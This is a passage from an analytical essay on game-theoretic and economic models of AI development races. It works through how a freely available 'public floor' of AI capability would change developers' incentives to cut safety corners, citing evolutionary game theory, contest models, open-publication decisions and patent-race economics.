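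$$s=\frac{2}{me}.$$

If e is 0.8, safety is 0.25 when m is 10, 0.5 when m is 5, and 1 when m is 2.5 or less. The formula follows from Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs, but they don't state it. In the 2013 model, the states would have taken no precautions.

Luck also changes the result about information. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, when m is above about 6, a race is more dangerous if everyone knows both states' capabilities than if each state knows only its own. Below that value, public knowledge makes the race safer. Public knowledge encourages corner-cutting when two states find they are close, but it can discourage a state that finds it is far behind. Which effect is larger depends on how much a small advantage is worth.

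Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A public floor would be little help against this kind of mistake, because the Air Force overestimated its rival, and testing a free model reveals only the minimum capability available to every competitor.

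In another version of their model, the loser also deploys its technology and contributes to the risk. Each state takes less care because its own precautions protect it less. If neither state knows its own capability or the other's, e is 0.9, and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses a safety level 45 percent lower than it would if only the winner contributed (provided it wasn't already at full safety). This could be a serious problem if the public floor is at a dangerous level of capability, since many people besides the winner could deploy the technology.

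However, a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are bitter rivals and the one behind is fairly capable, it may deploy an unsafe version because it has little chance of winning otherwise. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. When hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it is a mistake. Free technology could therefore make a race between bitter rivals safer if it brought a capable laggard level with the leader.

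A leader might do better to trade its knowledge for a concession. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, consider an agreement in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. Whether this prevents a race depends on the size of the gap between them. A public floor gives the laggard part of what the leader could have offered, without the laggard having to give up anything.

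### Two states that can pause

All these models let a developer choose how much safety to give up, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which concerns superintelligence, each of two states can only race or pause. A state that pauses is completely safe if it wins, while one that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. W, the prize for leading, plays the same role as e. The main addition is C, the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. If C is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. In the 2013 model, a disaster was never worse than getting nothing.

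Let P be the front-runner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let σ again be the uncertainty of the technology. With σ at 0.1, the paper's formulas make a joint pause an equilibrium if

$$C \ge 5.18\,W P - 1,$$

and a joint race an equilibrium if

$$C \le 19.7\,W(1-P) - 1.$$

The condition for a joint pause comes from the laggard, which is the harder of the two to persuade. The condition for a joint race comes from the front-runner, which is the first to give up racing as C rises. The paper doesn't discuss a public floor, but its formulas show what would happen if one removed a lead of twice σ:

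| Lead | W | Joint pause is an equilibrium if C is above | Joint race is an equilibrium if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| None | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 2σ | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

Suppose W is 1 and C is 3. With the lead in place, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, because racing is the laggard's best chance. Without the lead, both states might pause or both might race, depending on what each expects the other to do. If C is 5, removing the lead only does harm, because both states would pause with the lead but might both race without it.

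Reducing W lowers both limits on C in every row, which makes a joint pause easier to sustain and a joint race harder. With no lead and a C of 5, a joint race stops being an equilibrium once W is below about 0.61. A floor that closed the gap and reduced W below that level would leave a joint pause as the only equilibrium.

A floor could also affect C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. If free AI halved the value of a safe win but left a catastrophe just as harmful, C would double. So a free system that makes AI less profitable without helping the loser might still encourage a pause, provided the states already think a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race. In the 2013 model, a floor would not change the relative harm of a disaster, because a team loses only what it would otherwise have gained.

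## Safe and unsafe developers in an evolving population

The models so far assume that developers work out their best choice from what they know about their rivals. Evolutionary game theory drops that assumption and has developers follow simple habits, which spread as others copy the developers who do well with them. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces the method to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who used it in 1973 to analyse contests between animals. Payoffs represent fitness in biology and, in a model of companies, the success that others imitate.

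Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a strategy's success depends on how common it is. A developer that cuts corners on safety may do very well when its rivals are careful, but poorly once everyone cuts corners.

In the model of Han and colleagues, a developer A now and then compares itself with another developer B and copies B's habit with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}},$$

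where f is each one's payoff and β measures how strongly success drives imitation. If β is 0.1, as in many of their simulations, A copies a rival that earns 10 more than it does about 73 percent of the time. It also copies a rival that earns 10 less about 27 percent of the time, so mistakes can spread too.

Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random, and it either dies out or takes over the whole population before anyone tries another. Unsafe development is favoured in the long run if one unsafe developer is more likely to convert a safe population than one safe developer is to convert an unsafe population. In a large population, the favoured strategy is the one that earns more when half the developers follow each.

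### The payoffs

Two developers race to finish work that takes W rounds when done safely. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together. In every round they also divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. A developer that is unsafe throughout pays nothing and moves at speed s, but loses everything with probability p.

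Han and colleagues measure success by the average payoff per round. Unsafe developers finish in W/s rounds, so they earn the prize at s times the rate. The payoffs to the developer named on the left are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p) × [sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p) × [sB/(2W) + b/2] |

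With the paper's usual values (B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5) and p = 0.6, two safe developers earn 51 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 30.8 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe developer earns 61 and the safe one 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. In an evenly mixed population, safe developers average 25.8 and unsafe ones 45.9, so unsafe development spreads until everyone earns 30.8 instead of the 51 they would earn if all were safe.

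### The two thresholds

When B/W is much larger than b, as it is here, the market benefit and the cost of safety hardly matter. Without them, and with B/W as the unit, a safe developer earns 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)s against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. A wholly safe population therefore earns more than a wholly unsafe one when

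$$\tfrac12 > (1-p)\,\tfrac{s}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1-\frac1s.$$

But safety spreads only if it earns more in the evenly mixed population, which requires

$$\tfrac12 > (1-p)\left(s+\tfrac{s}{2}\right), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

The 3 appears because an unsafe developer can win the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer can win only half, and only against another safe developer.

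With s at 1.5, the thresholds for the risk of disaster are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough to make developers careful. Below 0.33, carelessness spreads and also gives developers a higher average payoff. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, because carelessness still spreads there even though developers would all get a higher payoff from safety.

The upper part of this zone is a coordination problem. If p is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67, a single unsafe developer among safe ones earns less than they do. (The paper doesn't give this boundary, but it follows from the payoffs.) Between 0.67 and 0.78, the population is still more likely to move from safe to unsafe through chance and imitation than to move back.

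Larger races are worse. Increasing the number of developers in each race from two to five raises the upper threshold from 0.78 to 0.94, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. The lower threshold stays at 0.33.

The lower threshold depends heavily on counting payoffs per round. That makes sense for companies that finish one product and start on the next, but less sense for a single decisive breakthrough, because finishing sooner doesn't increase a prize that can be won only once. In a variant not in the paper, which counts total payoffs and assumes a large prize, developers as a group do better if everyone is safe at any risk above zero, and safety spreads once p exceeds 0.67.

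### Why long races are different

In a long race the prize is so distant that developers live on what they earn each round. As B/W approaches zero, two safe developers earn 1 each in the example, and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p), so universal safety is better above p = 0.50. In an evenly mixed population, safety does better when

$$1+0.6 > (1-p)(2.4+2),$$

which gives a threshold of 0.64. The dilemma zone is therefore much narrower than in a short race, running from 0.50 to 0.64.

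That range applies only if every developer is either always safe or always unsafe. Han and colleagues also include a conditionally safe developer, which starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that people often behave somewhat like this. Including the conditional developer makes little difference in a short race, because it loses ground in the first round and the unsafe rival takes the whole prize. In a long race, losing ground in the first round reduces its total payoff by almost nothing, and it earns as much as its rival afterwards. Conditional safety then spreads whenever p exceeds c/b, or 0.25.

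So between 0.25 and 0.50, developers act safely although they would earn more if they all cut corners. This reverses the dilemma, and Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking may need encouragement in long races.

This conclusion depends on the paper's payoff table, which gives the conditional developer no risk of disaster against an unsafe rival, even though it cuts corners in nearly every round. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would be 0.50, exactly where universal safety becomes worthwhile, and the reversal would disappear. Han and colleagues get the same figure in a variant where one developer's disaster also wipes out its rival's payoff.

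### When regulation does harm

Regulation can lower "social welfare" in this model when it makes developers work safely even though the risk is so low that they would earn more by working fast. In these papers, "social welfare" means the developers' average payoff and excludes everyone else's gains and losses, so a policy that lowers it might still benefit the public.

Inspection is one form of regulation in the model. An unsafe developer that is caught loses its market income for that round. If inspectors catch unsafe developers half the time in a long race, the formulas imply that always-safe developers spread at any level of risk p, although when p is below 0.33, developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. In a short race, the same inspections have almost no effect because they don't affect the prize.

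Competitors can also punish or reward each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models safe developers who give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by refusing to collaborate with it. If the punishment stops both, developers who punish can spread against unsafe ones throughout the dilemma zone. But punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses unsafe development below p = 0.33. Rewards that speed up safe rivals don't have this side effect, but developers who accept rewards without giving any do better than those who give them, so few developers keep rewarding others.

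Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tested an arrangement that doesn't require anyone to know p. Before a race, two developers can pledge to be safe, and only a developer that breaks its pledge is punished. A developer that refuses to pledge can cut corners without punishment, but a rival that was willing to pledge will then usually cut corners too. In the simulations, the arrangement made developers safer in the dilemma zone without holding them back where the risk was low.

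A public floor would weaken at least one of these tools. Refusing to share technology does little to punish a careless rival that can download something similar for free.

### Adding a public floor

None of these models includes a public capability floor. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that Han co-wrote, identifies the coexistence of open and proprietary AI models as a gap in this research. The calculations below apply Han and colleagues' payoffs to a case with a floor, which they don't consider.

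A floor could lower the prize per round, B/W, by shrinking the prize B. It could also raise B/W by reducing the number of rounds W, because developers who start from the free technology have fewer rounds left to complete. If a floor halves both B and W, the ratio and the short-race thresholds do not change.

With r standing for B/W and the other values as before, universal safety is better for developers when

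$$p > 1-\frac{r+2}{1.5r+4},$$

and always-safe developers spread when

$$p > 1-\frac{0.5r+1.6}{2.25r+4.4}.$$

| Prize per round (B/W) | Universal safety is better above p = | Always-safe developers spread above p = | Conditionally safe developers spread above p = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

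Halving a prize of 100 per round moves every threshold by less than 0.01. Even a floor that destroys 90 percent of the prize leaves most of the dilemma zone in place, because the remaining 10 per round is well above the market benefit of 4. If some developers are conditionally safe, the dilemma does disappear, but only when the prize falls to about 1.1 per round, which would require a floor that destroys almost 99 percent of the original prize.

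Shrinking W can turn a long race into a short one, though it makes little difference to a race that is already short. Suppose the prize is still 10,000, p is 0.6, and the race takes a million rounds, as in the paper's long race. Conditionally safe developers spread easily, because p is well above their threshold of about 0.25. A floor that removes 99 percent of the rounds leaves 10,000 and raises the threshold to 0.44, so they still spread. A floor that removes 99.9 percent leaves 1,000 rounds and raises the threshold to 0.70, so unsafe developers take over. In this model, a floor is therefore most dangerous when it leaves everyone only a few rounds from the finish without reducing the prize.

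A floor might also reduce b, the income developers live on during the race. This matters most in a long race. If b falls from 4 to 3, the risk p above which universal safety is better rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the threshold for conditional safety to spread rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If b falls to 2, two safe developers spend their whole income on safety, and universal safety is never better for any p. Free safety tools would lower both thresholds. If they halve c while b stays at 4, the threshold falls to 0.25 for universal safety and to about 0.13 for conditional safety.

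Sharing the prize does far more in a short race than shrinking it. Suppose free copies of the winning technology transfer a share x of the prize from the winner to the loser, and that a disaster destroys both shares. When the prize is large, safety then spreads if

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{s(3-4x)}.$$

If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, the upper threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.67. If it gets half, the threshold falls to 0.33 and the dilemma disappears. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing the prize works only if the loser gains, and the winner's profits may go to customers instead if a free AI model is available.

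### Developers with unequal connections

In the models so far, any developer can race against any other and copy it. Real companies have different numbers of competitors, and some get far more attention than others. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put always-safe and always-unsafe developers on networks. Each developer races against its neighbours and sometimes copies one whose total payoff is higher.

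On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results were almost the same as in a fully mixed population. They differed on networks of 1,000 developers where most had only a few links and a handful of hubs had very many. In short races on these networks, unsafe development was less common across much of the dilemma zone, though it didn't vanish. The reduction was larger when a developer's neighbours also tended to be linked to each other.

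Hubs were more likely than other developers to be safe in these short races, probably because a hub's payoff depends on how its neighbours behave, and they tend to copy it. In the earlier example with p at 0.6, a hub with 40 neighbours earns 2,040 per round if it is safe and they all copy it, but only 1,232 if it is unsafe and they all copy it. Its high total payoff also makes it the neighbour they are most likely to copy. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, which removes the advantage of having many, most of the improvement disappeared.

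They also tried making the best-connected developers permanently safe. In a short race with p at 0.5, doing this to a small minority greatly reduced unsafe development among the rest. With p at 0.1, where unsafe development benefits developers more, most of the others did not change. Long races were much more sensitive to this intervention. One permanently safe developer in the largest hub, a thousandth of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the risk was so low that being safe left developers worse off.

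These results suggest that short races would become less safe if a public floor made developers more alike. A free model might let small companies compete in as many markets as the large ones. The network would then look more like the grid, and the dilemma zone would return to nearly its full width, from 0.33 to 0.78.

However, the inequality that helps in this model is in how many connections developers have, while a floor mainly reduces inequality in capability. Small companies could all download the same free AI model and still have few competitors and little influence. A floor might even create a new hub if developers who build on a popular free model also watch how its supplier behaves. The simulations suggest that a careful supplier in that position could make many others more careful, but only if they copied its conduct as well as its technology.

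## Who supplies the floor, and how many developers then race

A government might build a public floor, a developer might publish its model for its own gain, or the law might require a developer to publish. Once the floor exists, developers who previously lacked the means to race may join in. In Han and colleagues' model, where developers copy each other, races with more developers were more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the number of competitors matters, though the firms in their model decide how to use limited resources instead.

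### More firms, more speed

In their model, a firm that spends more of its resources on speed has a better chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so total speed rises and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it comes. (Gan gets a similar result in his main case, where each new laboratory brings its own computing power.)

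A simplified race, which is not theirs and leaves out timing, shows how this can happen. Each of n firms has the same resources, and firm i spends a share x<sub>i</sub> of them on speed. Its chance of winning is x<sub>i</sub> divided by the sum of all the firms' shares. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe is also x<sub>i</sub>. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. Firm i's expected payoff is then

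$$100\times\frac{x_i(1-x_i)-\sum_j x_j^2}{\sum_j x_j}.$$

With identical firms, the equilibrium share is

$$x=\frac{n-1}{3n-1}.$$

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff of each firm | Payoff of a firm that quits if the others carry on as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −27 |
| 6 | 29% | −18 | −29 |

A firm with many rivals starts with a small chance of winning, so it has more to gain by speeding up. It also has less reason to be careful, because some other firm will probably win anyway.

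The third column shows another result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Above a critical number of firms, which is three in the simplified race, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. With four firms in the table, each expects to lose 9 by racing and 27 by quitting. All four would prefer that nobody built AGI, but none can prevent it alone.

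Bueno de Mesquita thinks this helps to explain why heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. Rules that bind the whole industry would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep pace, so a firm could want them out of self-interest.

When the number of firms is below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can lower the risk of catastrophe, because firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical number, extra resources can raise the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

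A public floor would provide the support without the limits. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't consider one, but for a firm, downloading a capable model instead of building one is much like receiving extra resources. Judging by their analysis, this could make firms safer if only a few are able to race. Everyone else can download the same model, though, and if enough newcomers join to take the race past the critical number of firms, the extra resources add to the danger instead.

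### A careful public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to take more care. It adds that Switzerland is pursuing something similar.

A firm can have reason to slow down when a rival becomes more careful, even though that rival is easier to beat, because losing to it is less dangerous. In the simplified race with three firms, if one firm binds itself to spend 20 percent on speed instead of 25, the other two do best by cutting their own shares to 24 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 25 to 23 percent. The expected payoff of the firm that bound itself rises from 0 to 0.7, while each of its rivals gets 4. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding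 that a credible commitment to safety can slow competitors and leave every firm better off.

A public project has the same effect if it replaces a private firm. If a government ran one of the three firms and spent only 10 percent on speed, the two private firms would cut their own share to 22 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 20 percent.

If the project instead joins as a fourth competitor, the private firms stay at about 25 percent, because the project's caution slows them about as much as the extra competition speeds them up. A fourth private firm would have raised them to 27 percent, so a public entrant is still better. The chance of catastrophe falls slightly, to 24 percent, because the project sometimes wins.

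Suppose the project would give its technology away if it won, and that this would be worth 50 to each private firm, half as much as winning. The private firms then reduce their speed spending to about 23 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 22 percent. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, firms take more care when they have less to lose from defeat. This benefit comes from the promise to share the final technology. If the project also publishes its earlier models, it makes entry cheaper for everyone, including much less careful firms.

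### How many developers a floor brings in

A lottery contest gives a rough idea of how much cheaper entry matters. (None of the papers here applies it to a public floor.) Each developer chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if it were buying lottery tickets. Let V be the prize, E total spending and e one developer's spending. An extra dollar raises that developer's expected winnings by

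$$\frac{V(E-e)}{E^2},$$

and it stops spending when this falls to one dollar. If n identical developers race, each spends E/n, and so

$$E=\frac{n-1}{n}\,V.$$

For a prize of $90 million, three developers spend $20 million each, a total of $60 million. Six developers spend $12.5 million each, but their total is $75 million. If the floor that brings in the extra three also shrinks the prize, total spending still rises as long as the prize falls by less than 20 percent. At $72 million, a 20 percent fall, six developers spend $10 million each and the total is again $60 million.

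This calculation takes the number of developers as given, but a smaller prize also keeps some of them out. With a $90 million prize, each developer expects a profit of V/n² after paying for its effort, which is $10 million with three developers and $2.5 million with six. If it costs $10 million to get into the race, three will enter. Six will enter only if a floor cuts that cost by three quarters, to $2.5 million, and the prize stays at $90 million. If the prize falls to $80 million, five will enter and spend $64 million in all. With entry responding this way, a fall of about 17 percent in the prize is enough to stop total spending from rising.

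Total spending is a poor measure of how fast the frontier moves, because developers who work in secret repeat much of each other's work. If the frontier depends mainly on the largest budget, going from three developers to six slows progress, since each spends $12.5 million instead of $20 million. If different developers try different approaches and any of them might succeed, total spending is a better measure.

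The lottery contest also leaves out safety, and the prize has to fall further to offset the effect of extra firms on safety. In the simplified race with speed and safety, going from three firms to six raised the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 29 percent. If the harm from a catastrophe stays at 100, the value of a safe win has to fall by a third, from 100 to about 67, to bring the chance back to 25 percent. A fall of 20 percent leaves it at 27 percent. So a floor could leave total spending in the lottery contest unchanged and still make firms in the race with speed and safety less careful.

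### Which laboratory publishes

So far the floor has come from outside the race or from a government. Mladenovic and colleagues let the racers supply it. Each laboratory has a position in the race, d, and decides whether to publish its model. Publishing moves laboratory i forward by δ<sub>i</sub>, because outsiders fix bugs and suggest improvements and a better reputation helps it recruit. Publishing also moves each rival j forward by Δ<sub>ij</sub>, because the rival can study the model and build on it. A laboratory's payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival.

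If everyone else keeps their models closed, laboratory i gets

$$d_i-\max_{j\ne i} d_j$$

by staying closed and

$$d_i+\delta_i-\max_{j\ne i}(d_j+\Delta_{ij})$$

by publishing. It gains from publishing if the second is larger, that is, if

$$\delta_i>\max_{j\ne i}(d_j+\Delta_{ij})-\max_{j\ne i}d_j.$$

The right-hand side is how much publishing improves the best rival's position. Helping the other rivals does not hurt the laboratory unless it makes one of them the best.

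As an illustration, with figures that are not from the paper, suppose three laboratories are at 10, 8 and 3 points, and each would gain 1 point from outsiders by publishing its model. The leader's model would add 1.5 points to the second laboratory and 4 to the last. The last laboratory's model would add 0.2 to each of the others, because they already know most of what is in it.

| | Own position | Best rival's position | Payoff |
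|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory stays closed | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| First laboratory publishes | 11 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Last laboratory stays closed | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| Last laboratory publishes | 4 | 10.2 | −6.2 |

The laboratory in last place publishes its model, and the leader doesn't. The laboratory in second place publishes only if the leader would gain less than 1 point by learning from its model. Mladenovic and colleagues draw the same general conclusion, that a laboratory far enough behind gains more from outside help than it loses by strengthening the leaders.

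If followers supply the floor, it will usually be some way below the frontier. In the example it is at 4 when the leader is at 10.2, so it helps newcomers but doesn't close the gap between the top two. It may also be temporary. If the last laboratory reaches 9, publishing its next model might teach the leader as much as outsiders would contribute to the laboratory, which would then have no reason to publish.

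This model may overstate how much followers gain from publishing, because its payoff counts every point of distance equally. Moving from 7 points behind to 6.2 behind is worth as much as extending a lead by 0.8. If only the winner gets anything, a laboratory that far behind gains almost nothing from the improvement and would need another reason to publish, such as selling services to people who use its model.

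Laboratories can also publish in part, for example by releasing a model's weights without its training data. Mladenovic and colleagues represent openness as a number between 0 and 1, and the gains from publication are proportional to it. Partial publication can be best when it keeps a third laboratory from overtaking the second. In a modified example, full publication by the leader would lift the second laboratory by only 0.5 points but the last by 6. As the leader publishes more, its lead over the second grows, until the last laboratory draws level with the second at an openness of about 0.91. Beyond that point the last laboratory is the leader's strongest rival, and it gains 6 points for every 1 the leader gains. The leader's payoff is about 2.45 if it stops there and 2 if it publishes everything or nothing.

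Governments can change the decision by making publication more rewarding. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties, and Mladenovic and colleagues point out that a laboratory could put the savings into research, but that the exemptions don't depend on who is ahead. In the original example, the leader would publish only if an exemption were worth more than 0.5 points to it, while the last laboratory would publish without one. If everyone received an exemption worth less than that, it would reward the last laboratory for publishing, which it would do anyway, and the leader still wouldn't publish.

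Mladenovic and colleagues measure social benefit by total scientific progress. By that standard, the leader in the example ought to publish, since its model would add 6.5 points across the three laboratories. The measure doesn't count any danger from faster progress, but a government that accepted it might be tempted to require publication.

### When the law requires openness

A leader may also restrict openness to keep its customers, and a law that forbids this can backfire. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer that sells access to its model to a deployer, a company that adapts the model into a product such as the coding tool Cursor. In a second period, a rival offers another model, and the deployer can switch.

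Openness here is a matter of degree and covers published weights, documentation, tools and the right to modify the model. The developer can still charge for running it. More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. But much of what the developer discloses also helps the deployer adapt the rival's model later. Experience with the first model discourages the deployer from switching to the rival, because the more it has used that model, the cheaper further work on it becomes. In the basic version of the formal model, none of this experience carries over to the rival.

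Let η be the developer's openness in the first period, Q the amount of adaptation the deployer does then, and k the strength of its learning. When both developers charge the same low fee and are equally open in the second period, the deployer stays if

$$kQ\ge\eta.$$

The developer can therefore keep its customer by disclosing less, or by lowering its fee so that the customer does more adaptation and learns more. Xu and colleagues find three possible strategies, which they call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to one of their illustrations, where full openness is 1.5 and the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5.

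| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.19 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Leaves |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Stays |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the developer too much, so the developer opens everything and charges as much as it can while it still has the deployer's business. When learning is somewhat stronger, keeping the deployer is profitable, and the developer cuts openness sharply to do so. When learning is stronger still, a low fee leads to so much experience that the developer can be fairly open without losing the deployer.

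If the law requires full openness, the deployer will leave in the second period whatever the developer does, so the developer charges the high fee in the first. A developer that was already using Harvest changes nothing. One that was using Defend becomes more open at the same fee, and Xu and colleagues show that this raises total welfare, defined as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users. The requirement causes a problem when the developer was using Dominate, because the developer no longer offers the low fee.

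At a k of 0.26, for instance, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, while openness rises only from 1.41 to 1.5. The deployer does 42 percent less adaptation in the first period but 4 percent more in the second, because the rival's model is by then easier to adapt. Welfare, by Xu and colleagues' formulas, falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, an overall loss of about 3 percent. They call such a loss an openness trap.

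In this illustration, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range Xu and colleagues study. When k is between 0.237 and 0.257, the law also raises the fee, but welfare still rises. They find that the trap can disappear if some of the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model, or if disclosure helps the rival less. They also consider a rival that has to pay to enter the market. If that cost is low, a mandate can still reduce welfare. At intermediate costs, in the same illustration, a mandate that lets in a rival that would otherwise have stayed out raises welfare even after subtracting the cost of entry.

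Xu and colleagues hold the underlying quality of the models fixed, so their results concern prices and adaptation and can't show whether a mandate would speed up research. They do show how a mandate would affect a leader's income. In the example with k at 0.26, the developer earns 2.7 in the first period and 6.8 in the second if it can choose its openness, but 7.8 in the first and nothing in the second under the mandate. Their model has no accidents, but if an accident were possible, a developer under the mandate would have no second-period income from this customer to lose.

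## Leaders and followers when catching up becomes easy

Economists have asked since the 1980s whether easy copying speeds up research or slows it down. They have studied ordinary industries, where firms improve a product and rivals imitate it, and have tested some of their answers using patent records and laboratory experiments. None of their models includes a public floor, and the economists did not themselves draw the conclusions about one that follow.

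### When a small lead ends the race

In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent and the others get nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that a very small lead can decide such a race at the start, if the follower can see that it is behind and has no way to jump ahead. Suppose two firms each need ten months of work, at $5 million a month, to make a discovery worth $100 million, and neither can work any faster. A firm that starts a month late would have spent $45 million by the time its rival finished, and would get nothing. So it stays out, and the leader has no competition.

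Now suppose that someone publishes the results of the first six months of work. If the leader has got no further than that, both firms have four months left. If firms that finish together split the patent, each can expect $50 million for $20 million of spending, so the race resumes. If the leader has already done eight months of work, the follower is still two months behind and stays out. A floor that trails the leader doesn't restart this race, because a follower that relies on it is always behind by the lag, and here even a one-month lag keeps it out.

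Followers have more hope of catching up when progress depends partly on luck. Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled races in which effort makes progress more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They found that competition is most intense when the firms are close together, according to Song and Zhao (2018) in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*. Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012) write in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* that a large gap discourages the leader as well as the follower. A floor that narrows the gap could therefore make both work harder.

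Song and Zhao model when firms publish their own early results. Two firms need the solution to a first problem, which may be impossible, before they can start on a final product. Publishing the solution earns a reward but lets the rival start on the product too. A firm that succeeds early publishes, while one that succeeds later keeps the solution secret, hoping its rival will soon decide the problem can't be solved and give up. A public floor that included the solution would end that hope, since the rival would know the problem could be solved and could start on the product at once.

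### A race that never finishes

AI developers keep competing after each release, selling one model while they work on the next, whereas a patent race ends once someone wins. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models this kind of continuing rivalry. Each industry has two firms, and a firm that is behind has to catch up before it can take the lead.

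In the simplest version, a firm can be at most one step ahead. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) solves this case for firms that don't discount the future. A leader earns π₁ a year, each of two level rivals earns π₀, and a follower earns nothing. Research that succeeds at a rate of x times a year costs x²/2 a year. A follower can also catch up by copying, at an imitation rate h, even if it does no research.

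Let x be the effort of each level rival and y the effort of a follower. A little more effort costs x per unit, so a level rival keeps adding effort until x equals the value of taking the lead. By the same reasoning, y equals the value of drawing level. The yearly payoff in each position, counting expected gains and losses of position, is then:

- for a leader, π₁ − (y + h)x, because at rate y + h it loses a lead worth x;
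- for a level rival, π₀ + x² − xy − x²/2, because it may pull ahead or fall behind, and pays for research;
- for a follower, (y + h)y − y²/2.

Firms that don't discount the future care only about their long-run average, which is the same wherever they start, so the three payoffs must be equal. Setting the first two equal gives

$$x=\sqrt{h^2+2(\pi_1-\pi_0)}-h,$$

and setting the last two equal gives

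$$y=\sqrt{h^2+x^2+2\pi_1}-h-x.$$

Easier copying reduces x, because a lead is worth less when others soon copy it. But it also lets followers catch up more often, and in this version only firms that are level with each other advance the frontier. The leader does no research because it can't get more than one step ahead.

The table applies the formulas to a leader that earns $50 million a year (π₁ = 0.5, in hundreds of millions of dollars) and level rivals that earn nothing because they undercut each other (π₀ = 0). The average time to copy is 1/h.

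| Average time to copy | Effort of each level rival (x) | Follower's own effort (y) | Share of time the firms are level | Frontier advances per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never copied | 1.00 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 2 years | 0.62 | 0.16 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 1 year | 0.41 | 0.06 | 56% | 0.46 |
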